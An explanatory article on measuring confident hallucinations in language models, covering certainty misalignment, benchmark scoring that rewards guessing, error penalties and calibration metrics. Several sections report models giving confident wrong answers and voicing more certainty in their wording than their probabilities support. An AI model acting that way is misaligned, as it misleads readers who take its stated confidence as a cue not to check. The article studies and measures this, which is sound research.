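# Measuring confident hallucinations separately from uncertain errors

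## Hallucination, certainty and knowledge

A hallucination is a factually wrong answer that a language model gives as if it were true. Some, but not all, hallucinations happen because the model never learned the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, correctly answers "polar bear" when a plain prompt asks for the national animal of Greenland. When the prompt begins with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answers "Arctic fox". *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a hallucination despite knowledge, which is a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly and consistently under another prompt.

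The request for truthfulness may not be what changed the answer, because the plain prompt contained three worked examples of questions with their answers and the truthful prompt only one. Simhi and colleagues also give no figure for how strongly the model favoured "Arctic fox". The model may have given the fox slightly more probability than the bear, or nearly all of the probability, and the printed answer would be the same. Telling these situations apart requires testing what the model knows and measuring how certain it is of what it writes.

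### How the experiments question a model

The experiments use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers short factual questions from what it learned in training, without documents or web search. The questions come from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which pair each question with a reference answer. In these experiments, a hallucination is any answer that does not match the reference.

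A program can mark answers by comparing them with reference answers, but any flaw in the references then affects the marking. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) lists six wrong answers as examples of confident error. One is "Molly Parker", given in reply to a question about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The expected answer is June Lockhart, who played the part in the 1960s series, but Parker played it in the 2018 remake, so the model gave a defensible answer to an ambiguous question.

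Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly. A question can also end in abstention, when the model declines to answer or a mitigation method (any procedure that corrects or withholds wrong answers) withholds the answer.

Certainty relates to how a model produces text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the Greenland question the model gives "Polar" a probability of 0.6, "Arctic" 0.3 and "Musk" 0.1. Greedy generation always takes the most probable token, so it starts with "Polar" every time. Sampled generation picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would start with "Arctic" about three times in ten.

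A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely candidates. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the program squares them before rescaling, so the probabilities of the three candidates become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the most likely candidate is picked more often.

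If a different prompt moves the probability of "Arctic" to 0.45 and "Polar" to 0.40, greedy generation prints "Arctic" every time, although it is only slightly more probable. It would print the same word at 0.95. Researchers here use "certainty" to mean how strongly the model favors its answer, which they estimate from the output probabilities or from how much repeated samples agree.

### Four kinds of error

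Researchers cannot look up a fact in a model's parameters as they would in a database, so they infer knowledge from behaviour. They treat a model as knowing an answer if it consistently gives that answer under a plain prompt. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) introduced the abbreviations HK+ for a hallucination despite knowledge and HK− for a hallucination from lack of knowledge, where the model never produces the right answer in the test. *HACK* further divides each type by whether the model is certain and names the four resulting categories.

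| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer (HK+)** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model does not know the answer (HK−)** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

People make all four kinds of error. A well-known case from psychology illustrates certainty misalignment, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an analogy for errors despite knowledge. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often promptly answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Hesitation is more like wavering at a cash machine between two orderings of a code you have used for years, and entering the wrong one.

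An uninformed guess is a confident answer given without knowledge, as when a passer-by who has never heard of a street directs a tourist left without hesitating. *HACK* suggests that models may make such errors because they have memorised something false or because they are producing something plausible to fill a gap. Informed hedging is guessing because a blank earns nothing, as when a quiz team with no idea of the year of a battle writes down 1704.

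The term "uninformed guess" can mislead because it suggests doubt, when by definition it refers to a high-certainty error. "Hedging" can also mislead, because it suggests cautious wording. *HACK* sorts errors by measured certainty, not phrasing, so an informed hedge may be worded as a flat statement.

The metric concerns the certainty misalignment (CM) cell. The Greenland answer belongs in the top row, but we can't tell which side without a certainty figure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives examples that include this figure. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in the version tuned to follow instructions, ordinarily answers "hydrogen chloride". When the prompt opened with a child's request for help with a school project, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from the French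 company Mistral, correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of one of J.K. Rowling's books under the plain prompt, but named Rowling herself under a different one, with a probability of 0.99.

There are two arguments for separating errors by knowledge as well as certainty. The first is that high certainty in a wrong answer needs a different explanation depending on whether the model knows the right one. If a model has learned a falsehood, its high certainty is unsurprising, because the wrong answer is the best it has. Simhi and colleagues exclude these cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* to isolate errors that ignorance cannot explain.

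The other argument is that the two kinds of error need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should abstain, whereas a model that holds the fact may only need a better prompt or an adjustment to its internal computation. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. They applied it to 500 errors of each kind, across three models, two question sets and four styles of prompt. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of hallucinations despite knowledge, but never more than 3.2% of hallucinations from lack of knowledge.

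The gap is large, but the selection of cases explains part of it. An error counts as HK+ only if another prompt has already produced the right answer, so changing the prompt again should correct some of these errors. The result still supports the view that rewording a prompt does little to help when the model doesn't know the answer.

The distinction hardly matters to a reader, however, because a confident falsehood does the same damage whether or not the model could have answered correctly on another occasion. Certainty misalignment covers only some of the confident errors that people meet, so a method that removed every case of it would still leave the confident wrong guesses a model makes when it lacks the knowledge.

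### Measured certainty and doubt in words

A model can also express doubt in its answer, with phrases such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure, but". This expressed uncertainty is a property of the text, while certainty in the sense above is a property of the probabilities behind the text. A model can therefore express doubt when it is certain in that sense, or express none when it is uncertain.

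The more common finding is that models sound more certain than they are. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a "faithfulness gap", in which models often sound confident even when their repeated answers disagree. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number does not reliably help. Harsha and colleagues (2023), reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), found that models reported an average confidence of 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

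Training may be part of the cause. Developers tune models on people's choices between alternative answers, and *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) discusses 2024 research that found these choices were biased against hedged text. The same research found that deployed models tended not to express uncertainty even when their answers were wrong.

Conversely, a model may open with "I think" because similar passages in its training text do, even when its probabilities overwhelmingly favour the answer that follows. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses evidence that stated confidence partly reflects the language of the training data rather than the model's real uncertainty. However, in 2022 researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to state confidence levels that matched fairly well with how often it was right, and the match held up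 moderately when the kind of question changed.

Because of this gap, researchers use the word "confident" in two ways. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty. They reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that are confident in this sense, and label admitted uncertainty separately. Researchers who study certainty misalignment instead measure confidence by the model's probabilities or the agreement among its samples. A wrong answer that is worded without hedging but has a probability of 0.4 is confident by the wording test and may well fail the probability test.

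Both kinds of confidence make an error more harmful. Kim and colleagues argue that a confidently stated wrong answer gives the reader "no cue to check it". The answer "I am not sure, but possibly the Arctic fox" gives someone a reason to look it up, which "the Arctic fox" doesn't unless they already doubt it. Most readers never see token probabilities, so they can judge the model's confidence only by its wording.

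Many mitigation methods estimate a model's certainty from its probabilities, or by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, and withhold answers that fall below some level of certainty. These filters catch low-certainty errors, even boldly worded ones, but high-certainty errors pass through and look to the reader like any other answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues point to medicine and law as fields where people often take certainty as a sign that a decision is reliable, and where a high-certainty error could do serious harm.

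### From CHOKE to certainty misalignment

The filters, like much of the earlier research, are based on the assumption that models hallucinate when they are unsure. In February 2025 five researchers challenged this assumption in the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, then subtitled "High-Certainty Hallucinations in LLMs". They combined the test for knowledge from the 2024 paper with measures of certainty, and looked for errors that a model made with high certainty despite knowing the correct answer. They named these errors CHOKE, for Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence. To provoke these errors, they used two prompts, the child's school project and a story about two students, Alice and Bob, which included deliberate spelling mistakes. The first version showed that such errors occur and that filters based on certainty miss many of them, but it offered no remedy.

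Simhi and colleagues released a revision on 25 August 2025 with a new subtitle, "LLMs Hallucinate with Certainty Despite Knowing the Answer". They emphasized more how small a change of prompt can cause the error, and added their own mitigation method, which looks for signs of a coming error in the model's internal activity. The revised paper appeared in November 2025 in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

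*HACK* came out on 28 October 2025, shortly before the conference volume. Its ten authors include everyone who wrote the 2024 paper and everyone who wrote *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and it combines the two lines of work. *HACK* renames CHOKE "certainty misalignment" and treats it as one of four cells. It also renames the CHOKE-Score, which measures how well mitigation methods handle these cases, the CM-Score. *HACK* tests a wider range of ordinary-sounding prompts, since a story with planted spelling mistakes is a weak basis for claims about everyday use. Because the authors overlap, the three papers are successive stages of one research programme, not independent confirmations of each other.

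*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, a 2026 conference paper by other researchers, measures how much probability Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, give the correct answer when they commit to a wrong one. In the instruction-tuned versions, between 16% and 47% of hallucinations occurred with substantial probability on the correct answer, and the share rose with model size. It is therefore hard to attribute errors despite knowledge to the small size of the models in the earlier experiments. The result is weaker evidence about confident errors, because more probability on the correct answer leaves less for the wrong one, so many of these cases probably count as hesitation.

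## How accuracy and hallucination rates hide confident errors

Researchers usually judge a mitigation method by how much it lowers the hallucination rate or raises accuracy. Both measures count all wrong answers equally, whatever probability the model assigned to them. A method therefore gets the same credit for removing an error that was barely more probable than the alternatives as for removing one with a probability of 0.98.

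### Averaging over two kinds of error

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 80 with low confidence and 20 with high confidence. A filter that withholds doubtful answers removes 72 of the low-confidence errors and 2 of the high-confidence ones. Its developers can truthfully report that it removes 74% of hallucinations. But 18 of the 26 remaining errors are high-confidence, so the share of errors made with high confidence has risen from 20% to 69%.

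Suppose another method looks up every answer in an encyclopedia, regardless of certainty, and removes 74% of both certain and uncertain errors. Its overall figure is the same as the filter's, but it leaves about 5 certain errors, while the filter leaves 18.

| | Before | After the filter | After lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 80 | 8 | 20.8 |
| Certain errors | 20 | 18 | 5.2 |
| All errors | 100 | 26 | 26 |

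The overall removal rate is a weighted average, in which w is the share of the original errors that are certain:

overall removal = (1 − w) × (removal of uncertain errors) + w × (removal of certain errors)

For the filter, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When w is small, removing certain errors hardly changes the total.

We can therefore infer little about certain errors from an overall figure. If certain errors make up 20% of all errors (w = 0.2), a method could reach 74% by removing every certain error and 67.5% of the uncertain ones, or by removing no certain errors and 92.5% of the uncertain ones. We can be sure it removed some certain errors only if the overall rate is above 80%, which is 1 − w. At 90%, it must have removed at least half of them. If only 5% of the errors were certain, a method could reach 95% without removing any of them.

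Certainty-based filters are especially likely to produce this imbalance. The CM-Score addresses it by measuring the removal rate for certainty misalignment alone.

Comparing models by error rate has the same weakness. Two models that each get 10 of 100 questions wrong look equally reliable, even if one is certain of 1 of its wrong answers and the other is certain of 9.

### What the hallucination rate is divided by

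A hallucination rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30.

| Errors divided by | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 10% | How often a question ends in a wrong answer |
| The 70 questions answered | 14% | How often an answer is wrong |
| The 40 questions not answered correctly | 25% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

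Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the last of these denominators in AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and to treat abstaining as better than answering wrongly. A second model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect responses divided by the total number of incorrect, partially correct and unattempted responses.

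This rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer, and it can mislead about anything else. If the model in the example learned the answers to 10 of the 30 questions it had been abstaining on, it would have 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 25% to 33% without any new mistakes, because the denominator counts only wrong answers and abstentions.

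A model with a low hallucination rate can also give more wrong answers than right ones. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had one of the lower hallucination rates, at 26%, and Jackson and colleagues placed it among the more reliable models. But it answered 16% of questions correctly. The hallucination rate applies to the other 84%, so the model gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions.

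Scores have since risen a lot. The benchmark's main measure is the net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On the same page, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

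Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it got 22% of all questions wrong, or roughly 69% of those it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore answers more questions correctly, whether through knowledge or guessing, but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not in the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

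A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer, and a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero. In June 2026, before the benchmark's latest revision, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters and is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so it probably abstained on nearly every question.

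The net score does not fully solve this problem, because the same program would get a net score of 0. In November 2025 that would have put it fourth out of 36 models, since only three scored above zero and the best scored 4.8. The current leaders score well above that, even on a harder set of questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and the company dropped many that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The company's overall index of model ability gives accuracy twice as much weight as the hallucination rate.

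SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions from OpenAI, has similar complications. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed it to test whether models "know what they know", and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google maintains a revised version, SimpleQA Verified. The *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* page in Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, lists five measures, including the share of attempted questions that the model got right. That share is 86% for the model with 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

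Google combines this share with ordinary accuracy in the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two (a kind of average that stays close to the lower value). The example model would score 71%. But the research group Epoch AI reports only the share of questions answered correctly on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, because it finds that figure easier to interpret. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the model answered the other questions wrongly or abstained.

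### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The choice of measure also affects how models behave, because developers use benchmark scores to decide how to train models and which to release. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026) that this is one reason hallucinations persist. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

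Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that assigns an answer a 5% chance of being right can expect 0.05 points from guessing and none from abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday. If it guesses a date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

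Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under accuracy scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes that there are finitely many plausible answers and that at least one of them would earn the point. The model can't then consistently assign all of them a zero chance of being right, so at least one has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero.

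Most well-known benchmarks work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, examined ten that are prominent in public rankings. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates chat responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions may still favour guessing, because a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

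Two of OpenAI's small models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (gpt-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's table), clearly show the effect on rankings. The table below gives OpenAI's SimpleQA results for both, with the errors also divided by the two smaller denominators.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
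| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini makes fewer errors because it abstains on half of the questions. When it does answer, it is still wrong more often than right, and those errors matter most here because the model could have abstained.

Kalai and colleagues ran both models again and got similar results, with accuracy of 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. They then added to each question that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%, which showed that o4-mini's apparent advantage had come from guessing more often.

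When the rerun's prompt asked for guesses, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish the original errors, which the model made even though it could abstain, from those that appeared only when the prompt asked for guesses.

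### Stating the cost of an error

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Some national exams do this or used to, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the scoring rule, so that the model can use it to determine when a guess is worthwhile. They call this an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, where the prompt gives only the question.

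In their version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t points, where t is between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The same rule can take the form of a penalty. Subtracting t from every score makes a right answer worth 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t. Dividing by 1 − t brings the right answer back to 1 point and makes the wrong answer cost L points, where

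L = t / (1 − t)

Neither step changes which choice is best. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to 3, and 90% to 9. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary accuracy sets both t and L to zero.

The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The F-score is more lenient, because another answer raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. At an F-score of 71%, a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than about 35% sure, and this threshold can never exceed 50%.

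Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the penalty for mistakes makes comparisons between models fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does will each score better under different penalties, and no model that makes mistakes can be best under all of them. A model that is told the penalty can adjust to it, so a single model could come first at every threshold. The researchers acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be, so a test with a stated threshold is less like ordinary use. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, and a made-up expansion of an acronym, for example, is less serious than an overstated capacity limit for a lift.

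Training can also include penalties and credits. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models received rewards for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that incentives affect how often a model guesses, but wrong answers can fall overall even if confident errors do not.

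### The test on four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would make developers more likely to adopt a mitigation method. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four of the strongest models at the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The notes accompanying the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

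The mitigation was a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. The program returned the first answer if they were and "I don't know" if they weren't. When the prompt specified no penalty for errors, the model had no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers.

Each model received the questions with a closed rubric and with open rubrics for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

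| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric and no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, the check lowered all four models' scores. It withheld some right answers along with the wrong ones, and accuracy gives no credit for preventing errors. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero is partly due to a different procedure, which chose the better of two answers and so couldn't lose points by abstaining.

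At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. These negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although the stated rule made answering worthwhile only above those levels. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough.

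The shortfall is easiest to calculate for the closed rubric, because its answers don't depend on the penalty. The difference between the scores at penalties of 0 and 1 is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, and each further point of penalty subtracts that share again. At a penalty of 3, the closed-rubric scores without the check are roughly −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.8 for GPT-5, −0.9 for Grok 4 and −0.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. At a penalty of 9, they range from about −1.8 for Gemini 3 Pro to −3.7 for Grok 4. This calculation doesn't work for the open rubric, where each penalty produced a new set of answers.

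### What a penalty can isolate

A penalty for wrong answers separates errors from abstentions, but it doesn't separate confident errors from uncertain ones. At a penalty of 3, a model loses 3 points for a wrong answer whether it gave that answer a probability of 0.4 or 0.98. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that their framework doesn't distinguish errors by their degree of uncertainty.

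A stated threshold provides some information about confidence. If the prompt makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence and the model still gives a wrong answer, it has behaved as if it were confident. An experimenter can observe this without the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Asking the same questions at several thresholds would provide more information, because the experimenter could record the highest threshold at which the model still gives each wrong answer. This would distinguish hesitant errors that disappear at 50% from confident ones that remain at 90%.

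A model's willingness to answer is different from its measured certainty. A model might answer under a 90% threshold because its probabilities strongly favour the answer, or because it follows the instruction badly. The one case in which a model did not abstain more at a higher threshold shows that the instruction doesn't always work. An experimenter would have to measure certainty directly to tell which explanation is right.

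The consistency check is limited in a different way, because it removes an error only when the second answer differs from the first. The check will catch a wrong answer about 60% of the time if the model gives that answer in 40% of its samples, but only about 2% of the time if the model gives it in 98%. A method like this can therefore remove a large share of all errors while leaving nearly all of the most certain ones. This is an inference, since Kalai and colleagues did not measure how certain the models were of the errors that remained.

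Their published scores do show how many errors remained. I calculated the following figures from the closed-rubric scores, using the same subtraction as before. They are approximate because the scores are rounded.

| Model | Questions wrong before the check | Questions wrong after the check | Errors removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 68% | 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 68% | 7 points |
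| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 68% | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% | 3 points |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only one third for Claude Opus 4.5. A likely reason is that Claude Opus 4.5 already abstained on about a third of the questions when the prompt gave no scoring rule, whereas the others abstained on 7% or fewer. If it abstained mostly where its answers would have varied, the remaining errors were the ones it tended to repeat. The same method would then look much less effective on a more cautious model because a larger share of that model's errors were confident.

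Some of the remaining errors are uncertain. A wrong answer that appears in 40% of samples has a 40% chance of appearing again in the second sample, so agreement between two samples is only weak evidence of certainty. More samples would give a better estimate but would cost more than the $2,778.56 spent on the experiment with two.

Penalties may also do little about errors that a model makes with high certainty. Suppose a model acts on its probabilities and puts 0.98 on "hydrogen gas", the wrong answer in the hydrochloric acid example. By the formula for L, abstaining becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 49 points. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions, and one of its prompts takes away 100 points for a wrong answer. Under that penalty, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence, so a model that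 followed the rule strictly would also withhold every right answer it was less sure of than that.

The penalties also don't depend on whether the model knew the right answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations mainly to ignorance. They show that training a model to predict text will produce errors about facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Benchmarks that reward guessing then discourage the model from admitting that it doesn't know. This explains hallucinations from lack of knowledge well, especially hesitant ones, but it doesn't explain certainty misalignment, which a penalty-based score would count the same as a bad guess about a birthday.

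## What calibration and selective answering measure, and what they miss

Calibration measures use both the model's confidence in each answer, whether measured or stated, and whether the answer was right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Selective answering means giving only the answers above some confidence cut-off, as the filters described earlier do.

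The usual measures of calibration and selective answering each reduce all of a model's answers to one number. A model can score well on any of them and still make many confident errors.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

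ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly calibrated one, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. It was asked to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to state its probability of success for each. It then tried to resolve them. The main analysis covers the 87 that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its forecasts.

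| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Share resolved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Weighting each gap by its number of problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The model resolved 9 conjectures, when its own probabilities implied about 54. Few of its failures were highly confident, however, because it rarely stated a high probability. Only 6 of the 87 problems had a forecast of 0.8 or more and stayed unresolved. (These are failed forecasts, not false answers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

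A perfectly calibrated model can still make many confident errors. If a model gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence and 9,500 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but it has made 500 confident errors.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports something close to this in an audit of six leading models that searched folders of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its mean confidence on those answers was 94.5% and its accuracy was 94.8%, which is almost perfect calibration, but 5 of them were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers with confidence in the same range. Its mean confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%, with 21 answers wrong.

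Averaging over bins can also hide where the miscalibration lies. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an overall calibration error of 0.12 on a task of filling gaps in proofs, but at the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's calibration error was 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was 0.12. A user who relied only on the most confident answers would have found GPT-5.2's confidence much more accurate.

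### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins, whose number and width can change the ECE, by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 0.98 confidence adds 0.96 to the sum, six times the 0.16 added by a wrong answer given with 0.4 confidence.

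The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. If it is 70% confident in an answer, its expected score is 0.21 when it reports 0.7 and 0.30 when it reports 1 (lower is better).

The average can still be the same for models that differ in how often they make confident errors. A model that reports a confidence of 0.5 for every answer scores 0.25, however many it gets right. A model that reports 1 for every answer and is wrong a quarter of the time also scores 0.25, but it makes 25 confident errors in every 100 answers, while the first model makes none.

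ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them unanswerable without having seen a particular object or event. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103.

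ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The evidence for that pair is thin, since the two scores agree to three decimal places. Their human volunteer is a better illustration. This person answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, against Gemini's 82.7%, but had a Brier score of 0.105. A model can therefore earn a good Brier score either by being right more often or by recognising its likely mistakes, and the score alone doesn't show which.

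### Ranking answers by confidence

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them completely. On the conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had an AUROC of 0.714 despite its very large calibration error. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to judge how many the model would resolve. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found that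 several open models separated right from wrong answers well but had high calibration error.

Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. When the answers are ranked by confidence, 80 of the errors fall below every right answer and 20 fall above every right answer. A right answer outranks a wrong one 80% of the time, so the AUROC is a respectable 0.8, yet the 20 most confident answers are all wrong. Another model could reach 0.8 with its errors scattered through the middle of the ranking and none at the top. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) warns that equal AUROC values can conceal different concentrations of confident errors in security software.

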